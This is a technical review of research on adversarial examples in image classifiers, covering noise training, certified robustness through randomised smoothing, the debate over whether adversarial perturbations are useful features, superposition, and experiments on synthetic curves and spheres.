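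Results on ImageNet were similar. Noise training with σ up to 0.4 raised average accuracy over 11 corruptions from 45.0% to 52.6%, but lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% at reduced contrast.

Even the benefit against noise was fragile. When the team added noise directly to the pictures, the noise-trained ImageNet network classified 67.5% of them correctly, compared with 40.3% for the ordinary network. On the published test files, which are noisy pictures saved as JPEGs, the noise-trained network scored 40.3% and the ordinary one 36.6%. The compression had altered the noise in a way that people can hardly see, and nearly all of the advantage disappeared. Geirhos and colleagues had seen a similar failure when they switched from salt-and-pepper to uniform noise.

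On handwritten digits, errors in random noise did not predict adversarial errors. Another group's adversarially trained network resisted small perturbations, but its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. When a fifth of the pixels turned black, it scored 27.5% against 81.4%. The network had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding at half brightness undoes any change smaller than 0.5 to a pure black or white pixel, so it defeats an attacker limited to smaller changes. But noise with σ = 0.3 pushes nearly 5% of black pixels past the halfway point, and rounding them to white makes those errors larger.

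The paper recommends testing new defences in random noise as well as under attack. Several defences that had only made errors harder for attacks to find also failed to improve accuracy in noise, so this test would have exposed them with little effort. But the digit network would have failed it too, even though it resists small perturbations.

### What happens as noise errors approach zero

The formula implies that reducing the error rate in noise of a fixed strength moves the nearest error away very slowly. At σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 when the error rate is 1%, 0.31 when it is one in a thousand, and 0.60 when it is one in a billion. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very strong noise, σ = 0.6, keeping errors more than 5.0 away would require an error rate below one in 10¹⁵. An ImageNet picture changed by less than 5.0 can look almost the same as the original.

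No useful model can have an error rate of exactly zero under Gaussian noise. The noise has some chance, however small, of turning a picture of a dog into almost any other picture, including one of a cat. A model that never changed its answer would have to answer "dog" for almost every picture.

Current training methods do not come close to these rates. A CIFAR-10 network trained and tested with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. A computer can generate unlimited noise, but the training set has only 50,000 different pictures, so more pictures from P might reduce the error on noisy test pictures.

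The same arithmetic helps explain why noise training protects less well than adversarial training against adversaries with small budgets. If a network's boundary is 0.23 from a picture and training adds noise with σ = 0.1, moving the boundary out to 0.50 lowers the noise error by only one percentage point, and the first 0.08 of that move provides nine-tenths of the gain. At 0.50, only one noisy copy in about 3.5 million crosses the boundary, so training has almost no errors left to learn from. An adversary with a budget of 0.50, however, finds an error every time until the boundary is more than 0.50 away. In the experiments, adversarial training had a larger effect than noise training on the distance to the nearest error, but a smaller effect on how much noise the networks tolerated.

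### Turning the formula into a guarantee

Ford's formula estimates where an attack will succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used the same geometry to prove where it cannot. In randomised smoothing, a network classifies many noisy copies of a picture, and the answer is the class with the most votes. If a share p of the copies, more than half, receives the winning class, then no change shorter than

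R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. The proof considers the worst network that could have produced that share:

1. An attacker moves the picture by δ, and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it.
2. All we know about the network is that the region where it answers "dog" held a share p of the original cloud.
3. The move thins the cloud most on the side it leaves behind. Of all the regions that held a share p, the one that loses most is therefore everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
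4. After the move, that region holds Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the cloud, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R.

Every other region keeps at least as much, so "dog" still wins. With σ = 0.1 and 99% of the votes, R is again 0.23. For the network on its own, this was an estimate of the distance to the nearest error, but for the vote it is a distance within which the answer cannot change. The network can still fail on a single picture much closer than that, and the winning class is not guaranteed to be correct.

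Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen's team estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. The resulting guarantee has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the guaranteed radius to about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and about 3.2σ with 10,000, even if the network classifies every copy the same way. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds.

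On ImageNet, the vote was correct and guaranteed not to change within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of pictures. Stronger noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. The version that did best at a radius of 3.0 classified only 44% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 67% for the version that did best at 0.5. These radii are small. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, alters each value by about a third of one brightness level. By comparison, letting each value change by up to 4/255 allows a change of length 6.1.

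### Later results with randomised smoothing

Smoothing also creates a distribution shift, because the network has to classify noisy pictures instead of ordinary photographs. Cohen's team dealt with this by training the network on noisy pictures. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) instead put a ready-made diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The guarantee still holds because the proof doesn't depend on how each noisy copy is processed.

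The diffusion model makes mistakes, so the classifier receives pictures that differ slightly from real ones. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) trained the classifier on the noise that hurt its accuracy most. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trained a single network to denoise and classify in one step. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures that each method classified correctly with a guarantee that held to at least the stated radius.

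| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Diffusion model and ordinary classifier (2022) | 62% | 54% | 30% |
| The same, classifier trained on random noise | 68% | 59% | 39% |
| The same, classifier trained on worst-case noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| Single network, largest version (Lei and colleagues) | 64% | 51% | 33% |

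Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so their 74% has a standard error of about 4 points. They found the same pattern on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, with 62.8% for worst-case noise and 57.0% for random noise at a radius of 0.5. Lei and colleagues compared older methods and found that adversarial training of a smoothed classifier raised the guaranteed share on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 15% to 25% at 2.5. Searching for the worst case during training evidently helps even when the guarantee depends only on votes under random noise.

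The classifiers in the table differ in size, which accounts for some of the gaps. Lei's team ran the 2022 method with a smaller classifier, and the method reached 61%, 41% and 21%, below their own network at every radius. It also took almost four minutes per picture, while a smaller version of their network took six seconds with the same number of noisy copies.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) avoid running the network on thousands of noisy copies of the picture. They treat the network as linear around the picture, calculate how noise would spread through it and sample from the result, which is up to 494 times faster on small devices. But the linear approximation is meant for small changes, and noise with σ = 0.25 moves a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture a Euclidean distance of about 97. The resulting radius is a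 guarantee for the real network only if the approximation does not overstate the winning class's share of the votes.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, take a separate approach that needs no noise. They build networks whose output can never change by more than the input does. If the output is 0.5 away from a different answer, no input change smaller than 0.5 can change the answer, and a single run of the network proves this with certainty. Earlier networks of this type mostly had at most 32 million parameters. They scaled them to between one and two billion, and raised guaranteed accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0 by up to 8 points.

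Smoothing can also lose its guarantee when a system discards the noisy copies that the network classifies with low confidence and counts only the remaining votes, as some systems do. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting the share of the remaining votes into the usual formula can give a false radius.

In Khilji and colleagues' simplest example, noise with σ = 1 is added to a single number. Copies below −1 vote for one class, copies above +1 vote for the other, and the system discards everything in between. For an input of −0.1, the first class gets 18.4% of all copies and the second gets 13.6%, so the first has 57.6% of the remaining votes. The formula then gives a radius of 0.19, although the answer changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. They also found that answers changed within the radii calculated this way for a published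 filter. Their general remedy is to keep the discarded copies in the total. The two-class version of the formula, ½σ · [Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)], then gives the correct radius of 0.1.

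## Classifiers trained on adversarial images with wrong labels

A network's error rate in random noise can be used to estimate how close the nearest error lies, but it doesn't explain why the network makes errors there. Defects such as overfitting are one possible cause, and better training might remove them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) instead argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that pictures contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, that networks learn these patterns because they help, and that an adversary can reverse them. Their main evidence is a network that learned to recognise ordinary pictures from training pictures whose labels looked wrong.

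### Useful features and robust features

In the paper, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 under P. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if

E_P[y · f(x)] > 0

so it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is robust if it still predicts the label after the worst change δ within the adversary's budget:

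E_P[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

This example uses the earlier two-class sensor, whose readings average −1 for one class and +1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It adds a second sensor with independent noise, whose readings average −0.01 and +0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.0025. The second sensor's signal is a hundred times weaker but more reliable, because each average is four standard deviations from 0 instead of two. The adversary can change each reading by up to 0.02.

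| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness after the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| Original sensor | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Faint sensor | 0.97 | −0.97 |

The most accurate rule multiplies each reading by its class average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 and 1,600. Its error rate is 0.0004%, compared with 2.3% for the original sensor alone. Under attack, the typical score for class B falls from 20 to −12 and the error rate rises to 99.7%. A rule that ignored the faint sensor would have an error rate of 2.5% under the same attack.

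Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this problem. They find that training against an adversary in effect treats faint inputs as noisier than they are, so the classifier relies on them less.

### The experiment step by step

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so the team tested the idea indirectly:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a target class for each training picture. In one version the target was random. In the other it was always the next class in a fixed order, so the target for every dog was "frog".
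3. They used projected gradient descent to alter each picture so that the network would assign it to the target class. The straight-line distance was at most 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness levels per value if spread evenly.
4. They labelled the altered picture with the target class. A picture that still looked like a dog now had the label "frog".
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

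They did the same with a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would label 10% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. In the next-class version, a network that learned from visible shapes would call dogs frogs and get nearly every ordinary picture wrong. The new network labeled 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly and assigned only 16.2% to the next class. Only the small alterations connected the label "frog" with real frogs in its training set. If the alterations had worked only because of a quirk in the original network, learning them would not have helped the new network classify ordinary pictures.

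The patterns also occur outside the standard test set. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set of Recht and colleagues, the new networks scored 55% (random target) and 44% (next class). A control experiment used an adversarially trained network, which should rely much less on faint patterns, to alter the pictures. A new network trained on the next-class version labeled only 5.8% of ordinary pictures correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class, so it had learned from the shapes.

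This account also suggests that many adversarial examples fool networks they were not designed for because networks trained on similar data learn similar faint patterns. The team trained five types of network on the next-class pictures. The types that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Keeping only the robust features

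In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the faint patterns from the training data. They took an adversarially trained network and treated the outputs of its second-to-last layer as robust features. For each training picture, they started from another picture chosen at random, altered it until its features nearly matched those of the training picture, and gave the result the training picture's label. Any pattern that the robust network ignored came from the random starting picture, so it should no longer predict the label.

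They then trained a new network in the ordinary way, with no adversary. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered pictures | Attack, distance 0.25 | Attack, distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robust features only | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
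| Ordinary training, ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images made a normally trained network much more robust, so its vulnerability depended partly on the data. It was still far less robust than the adversarially trained network.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Accuracy at distance 0.5 was 18.9%, close to the original figure. When the attack could change every value by up to 4/255, a network trained on robust features scored 12.4%. They also tried three self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled pictures before a simple classifier is added. With the least robust of the four training methods, accuracy under the 4/255 attack was 0.2%. They conclude that the data are not the only source of vulnerability.

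### Errors that the training distribution teaches

In P, the faint pattern for "frog" usually occurs in pictures of frogs. In Q, an adversary has added it to pictures of dogs, so the pattern indicates the wrong answer, although the visible shapes still indicate a dog. A network that labels such a picture "frog" is using a relation it learned from P. Training on more pictures from P would reinforce the error, because they would include more frogs with the frog pattern.

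The roadside detector also erred by using a pattern from its training data, but that pattern was a texture produced by the game engine, so testing on real roads revealed the problem. The faint patterns in CIFAR-10 also predict the labels of new photographs, so a network that uses them scores better on an ordinary test.

More data from P can still help with adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues point out that robust training discards some of the information in each image, so it should need more images. *The four worlds hypothesis* (2019), a set of lecture notes, describes a problem in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the input dimension.

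The notes also describe a problem in which every useful feature is weak. Suppose each of 3,072 inputs averages +0.051 for one class and −0.051 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Together the inputs separate the classes with an error of about 0.2%. But an adversary who can change each input by 0.102 can make either class look exactly like the other, so no classifier can then beat guessing. Accuracy falls here entirely because the changes remove the information about the class, whereas altered photographs that people can still recognise retain that information.

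### Perturbations without a useful pattern

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. The most direct challenge was *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Ordinary attacks follow the gradient towards the target class, so they may add real features of that class. For example, an attack that makes a classifier label a photo of a dog as an aeroplane might make the photo bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky.

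To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten additional networks and searched for changes that fooled the original network while the other ten still gave the correct answer. The search reduced

loss(original network, target class) + average loss(ten other networks, correct class)

The resulting pictures fooled the original network about 99% of the time but hardly ever fooled a newly trained one. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of attack.

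| Attack and budget | Fools a fresh network | Correct label after training on the pictures | Next class after training on the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, distance 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, distance 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary, 8/255 per value | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 per value | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's images learned the visible shapes and almost nothing that helped them predict the correct labels. Even with the ordinary attack, the effect was weaker than in the original experiment, and at a perturbation size of 8/255 the networks relied more on the shapes than on the faint patterns. How strongly a network relies on the faint patterns therefore depends on the attack used to make its training images.

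Nakkiran also constructed a problem that has no faint patterns. The pictures are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. A network trained on 10,000 pictures until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels failed on almost every test picture after changes of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network. More data or less training could reduce this vulnerability because it comes from overfitting, but they could not reduce one that comes from a pattern that predicts the label.

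Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They say they had not meant to claim that useful features are the only cause, but maintain that fixing defects in the networks would not remove the vulnerability from those features. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since a new network learned nothing useful from perturbations that did not fool other networks.

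### Other objections to the experiment

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version. Engstrom and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. Random labels make the feature useless, but moving it slightly towards each new label makes it slightly predictive again. If every cat is labelled "dog", the attack lowers the feature only from +1 to +0.9, which still indicates a cat. The next-class accuracy of 43.7% is therefore better evidence for useful faint patterns than the higher random-target accuracy of 63.3%.

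Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature empty. Changing the value of any robust feature only at inputs that never occur under P gives a new feature that is just as useful under P, but that a small change to the input may reverse. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, makes a related point by adding a useless, fragile term to a useful, robust feature. The objection to the definition is sound, but it does not explain the experiment's result. According to the reply, an attack on Goh's combined feature would reverse only the useless term, and a network trained on the next-class pictures would then fail on ordinary ones.

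Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might simply be copying the old one, since every label in the altered dataset matches the old network's prediction. But nearly every label in Nakkiran's dataset also matches the old network's prediction, and a new network trained on that dataset learns almost nothing about the correct labels. Matching the old network's predictions is therefore not enough to explain the result.

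Li and colleagues question how useful the faint patterns are. They trained networks on pictures that kept only the features of an ordinary classifier, as in the last row of the companion experiment. Accuracy with the worst of their four training methods was 31% of what the same method achieved with the original pictures. When the pictures kept only robust features, the lowest figure was 79%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods. The patterns may therefore matter mainly to networks that learn from labels throughout, but those are the networks whose errors the original experiment was meant to explain.

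### More features than dimensions

In 2025, some researchers looked for the cause in how networks store features. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think networks represent each feature as a direction in this space. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature changes the apparent strength of others.

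Suppose a network stores evidence for four classes in two dimensions, with A pointing right, B up, C left and D down. A picture has evidence of 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and none for C or D, so the network outputs A. If an adversary raises the evidence for C to 0.15, it cancels part of the evidence for A, leaving 0.35. The network now outputs B, although the evidence for B has not changed and the picture still has more evidence for A. With four dimensions, one for each class, the adversary could get the output B only by giving the picture more evidence for B than for A, and then B would be correct.

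Storing features this way costs little under P if they rarely occur together. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on a task like this, in which the correct class is the one with the most evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempted attacks all failed. With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and one can predict their direction. To turn class j into class k most efficiently, the input should move in proportion to

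W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W_e is the matrix that maps inputs to the stored activations, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The attacks that projected gradient descent found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

The team also varied which features occurred together in the training data. When the features were independent, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. A strong co-occurrence pattern forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Superposition could therefore produce both attacks that transfer and attacks that work on only one network.

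Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, except for one dip in vulnerability where they arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Changing how rare the features are also changes the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the effect look smaller.

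### How far the evidence goes in image classifiers

The small networks show that superposition is enough to cause adversarial errors. They provide less evidence about what share of these errors it causes in image classifiers, because the evidence-counting task has no faint patterns like those Ilyas and colleagues studied.

Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in ResNet-18, an image network, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of features, and treated a lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 had lower errors. This suggests that robust training reduces superposition, but not that superposition caused the vulnerability. The account based on useful features predicts the same result, because a network that stops using faint patterns has fewer features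 to store.

They also found that adversarial pictures activated more features than ordinary ones. In the last group of layers, projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. This is consistent with an attack that works through many interfering features, but pushing the network towards a wrong answer could also cause the extra activity.

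Stevinson and colleagues changed superposition in image classifiers by narrowing the layer just before the final answer. With two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the arrangement of the class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other eight classes, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions. These correlations concern the form of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed. Attacks also succeeded with ten dimensions, so crowding in that layer can't be the only cause, although earlier layers may still have been in superposition. The paper claims only that superposition is a sufficient cause.

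If superposition is a major cause, more data from P would not remove it, because the features that share dimensions would still rarely occur together in those data. A wider network might help if it used the extra dimensions to separate these features. The most direct test would be to reduce superposition throughout a trained image classifier, leave everything else unchanged and count how many attacks still succeed, but Gorton and Lewis know of no way to do this.

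## A classifier trained on 66 million computer-drawn curves

Photographs make it hard to test whether unlimited training data would remove adversarial errors, because their supply is limited and people sometimes disagree about the labels. Kindermans and Staats, in *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), avoided both problems by using pictures that a computer can draw and label in any quantity. Each picture shows a curve, and the network must decide whether the curve crosses itself.

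### How the computer draws and labels a curve

The main generator starts from 1,200 random numbers, which set the strengths, frequencies and phases of 300 waves. The sum of the waves traces a smooth path. The generator marks 100 points along this path, joins them with straight lines and checks whether any lines cross, which gives the correct label. About 65% of the curves do not cross themselves.

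The generator then turns the points into a greyscale picture of 60 by 60 pixels. A pixel whose distance from the nearest point is u pixel widths gets the brightness

e^(−u²)

on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker can follow gradients through this whole process and adjust the 1,200 numbers instead of the pixels. The result is always another picture that the generator can draw, and the computer can work out its new label.

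Kindermans and Staats trained ResNet-34, a standard image network, on 66,355,200 curves without ever repeating one. ImageNet's training set is about 55 times smaller.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

After training on 66 million curves, the network classified 98.75% of new curves correctly, compared with 89.35% after about 33,000 and 97.95% after about two million. Accuracy was still rising slowly, so 66 million curves were nearly enough to reach the large-sample limit. The network also scored 98.72% on curves from a second generator, which uses polynomials instead of waves.

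Most of the classifier's mistakes were on difficult curves. To measure difficulty, the authors altered the numbers behind each curve until its true label changed. The smallest alteration they tried, 0.01875, changed the true label of 6% of all curves but 53% of the misclassified ones. In many of these, the crossing was hard to see.

They then made adversarial changes to the pixels, each with a Euclidean length of 0.15. A change this small is hard to see, since it averages less than one brightness level per pixel if spread evenly. The changes reduced accuracy to 12.86%, far worse than always answering "no crossing". Obvious crossings were about as vulnerable as doubtful ones.

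Next, they restricted the attack to curves the generator can draw. They tried nine sizes of change to the 1,200 numbers, and even the most effective, 0.075, left accuracy at 94.8%. Larger changes often altered the true label or made the curve easier to classify. The curves the network now misclassified tended to be closer than average to a change of label, so many were also hard for people to classify.

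Finally, they trained a network on pictures with random noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to every pixel. Under the pixel attack of length 0.15, this network was right 92.84% of the time. Training with noise therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the remaining errors were again mainly on difficult curves.

### Why unlimited data left the errors in place

Training reduces the average error under P, and inputs that P never produces do not count towards that average. Suppose a linear classifier has one useful input and 3,400 others that are always 0 in the training data. Gradient training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the 3,400 weights keep their random starting values whether there are a thousand examples or a billion. If those weights are +0.03 or −0.03, an adversary who changes each unused input by 0.01 can move the score by

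3,400 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 1.02

which is enough to reverse a score of 1.

Training on pictures of curves similarly leaves the network unconstrained in most directions. The two coordinates of each of the 100 points determine all 3,600 pixels in a picture, so the pictures can vary in at most 200 independent ways. The set of pictures that the generator can draw, called its data manifold, is a curved surface of at most 200 dimensions in a 3,600-dimensional space.

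An attacked picture can be very close to this surface without lying on it. Each attacked picture is at most 0.15 from its original, so the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most 0.15. But the generator leaves every pixel more than about 10 pixel widths from the curve black. If the attack brightens one of those pixels by even a thousandth, no choice of the 1,200 numbers can produce the resulting picture.

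A budget of 0.15 also allows very little movement along the surface. By a rough calculation from the brightness formula, shifting a curve 100 pixels long sideways by 1/75 of a pixel uses the whole budget. Such a shift can hardly affect whether the curve crosses itself, unless it very nearly does so already. To have much effect, the pixel attack therefore had to move off the surface, to images for which the training data had not determined the network's answers.

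### Noise training on larger pictures

The earlier formula for a flat boundary helps explain how the added noise can protect against attacks. If a boundary passes 0.15 from a clean picture, noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 carries 3% of the noisy copies across it, and training on those copies can push the boundary away. In the linear example, noise would make the unused inputs vary, so their leftover weights would cause errors and training would shrink them. Kindermans and Staats instead describe the noise as inflating the manifold like a balloon, so that the attacked pictures fall inside it. This is not quite accurate, because the noisy pictures are typically 4.8 from the clean ones and almost never within 0.15.

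Noise training had helped much less when Ford and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, possibly because those pictures have more dimensions. Kindermans and Staats therefore repeated the experiment with pictures of 120 by 120 pixels.

| Test | 60 × 60 pixels | 120 × 120 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered curves | 98.75% | 99.59% |
| Most effective change within the manifold | 94.8% | 98.62% |
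| Noise-trained network, pixel change of 0.15 | 92.84% | 96.50% |
| Noise-trained network, equal change per pixel (0.15 and 0.30) | 92.84% | 88.52% |

The larger pictures show crossings more clearly, which probably explains the gains in the top two rows. But without noise training, the network became more vulnerable to pixel changes. Noise training restored much of the robustness, though the bottom row is the fairer comparison, because in a picture with four times as many pixels, a change must be twice as long to alter each pixel by the same amount. By that standard, the noise-trained network was less robust than before.

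The authors expect the problem to get worse, because the volume around the manifold grows exponentially and covering it may take ever more data. Training with noise also produces few errors to learn from. With noise of 0.08, for example, only about one noisy copy in 11,000 crosses a boundary 0.30 away.

Real photographs also have less reliable labels. One ImageNet picture, for example, prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries. The paper predicts that a larger and cleaner ImageNet would make noise training somewhat more effective, but that classifiers trained on it in the ordinary way would still have adversarial examples.

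### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Adversarial errors can also occur on the manifold itself. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues used points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The network has to identify which sphere a point is on.

After training on 50 million different points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. The team then found errors by moving points along their own sphere. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

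P can produce these errors, so leaving the manifold does not explain them. They are close for the same geometric reason that links noise errors with adversarial errors. If a share μ of the points on a sphere in n dimensions are errors, the average distance to the nearest one is at most about

−Φ⁻¹(μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the bell-curve share. In 500 dimensions this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and still only 0.23 for one in ten million.

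Here more data could remove the errors entirely, given a suitable model. The team also trained a network that assigns a point to the outer sphere when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

where the z values are the point's coordinates after a rotation. This rule is perfect if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. With a fresh supply of points throughout training, all 500 did. With a fixed set of a million points, most did not (the paper gives both 325 and 394 as the number outside the range), yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. In a random point, coefficients that are too high and too low mostly cancel out. An adversary can instead move the point towards a direction where the coefficient is wrong.

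*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports a method that performs nearly perfectly on the same spheres with a modest amount of data. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while a pair that includes an outer point is at least about 1.64 apart. Linking every pair of points closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore connects the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated. So the errors on the spheres are avoidable, even without tens of millions of examples.

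The limit for spheres also doesn't apply directly to pictures. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits but was on average 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, much closer than its error rate required.

### Letters, clothes and faces

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) directly compared errors on and off the manifold. For one dataset, a computer shifted, rotated and stretched the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, so the manifold is known exactly. They also used handwritten characters, pictures of clothes and photographs of faces, and trained generative models to approximate the manifolds of these images.

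For each ordinary adversarial picture, the researchers looked for the closest point on the letter manifold and almost always found the original letter. The attack had therefore left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Attacks restricted to the manifold also succeeded, but such errors were much harder to find. The changes looked like meaningful edits, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8.

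As the number of training pictures rose from as few as 250 to as many as 40,000, test errors became rarer and attacks on the manifold succeeded less often. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before, except against networks with adversarial training. This supports the explanation from the curves, since more examples from P correct errors on inputs that P can produce but do little to correct errors on other inputs.

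Kindermans and Staats reply that both studies placed the classes on separate manifolds, with no ambiguous cases between them. A handwritten 1 and a handwritten 7 can be indistinguishable. Without a true boundary on the manifold, neither study could measure whether its errors were on difficult examples. They also point out that the points on the spheres do not represent sights or sounds, so it makes no sense to call a change to them too small to notice.

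The reply explains many, but not all, of the errors on the manifold. Restricted attacks still lowered accuracy on the curves from 98.75% to 94.8%, and Kindermans and Staats acknowledge that some of the misclassified curves were far from the true boundary. The spheres also show that a network can have errors very near most inputs even when no examples are ambiguous, regardless of how people would perceive the movement.

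### The uncertain manifold of photographs

Nobody can check exactly whether an altered natural photograph is still on the manifold. Kindermans and Staats note that lenses distort pictures in different ways and that compression adds its own patterns. A slight ripple that one camera could never produce might be normal for another.

Sensor noise makes the edge of the manifold even less clear. Random noise of 1% of full brightness in every pixel value, about what photon noise gives in a well-lit pixel, moves a CIFAR-10 picture by about 0.55, which is further than many attacks move it. Noise could in principle produce almost any small pattern, including an adversarial one, although the chance is tiny. The photographs that cameras can produce therefore form a layer with some thickness, and being outside it is a matter of degree.

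Developers have tried to defend classifiers by using a generative model to move each input back towards the manifold, but attackers have got past these defences. Kindermans and Staats blame the failures on the difficulty of learning an accurate manifold rather than on the idea itself.

Their experiment also does not rule out a role for the faint but useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found. Those patterns occur under P, and only their combination with the wrong shape is unusual. On the curves, by contrast, most successful changes came from directions in which P does not vary. Both mechanisms could contribute to errors on photographs.

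### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published defences with the AutoAttack collection and records any stronger attack result that researchers find. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per value, the highest known accuracy under attack is 73.71%, from a network that classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly. An ordinary network scores 94.78% on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack. A well-known adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 44.04% under attack.

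Another network appears to do better, scoring 75.28% under AutoAttack, but stronger attacks reduced its score to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best known score on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

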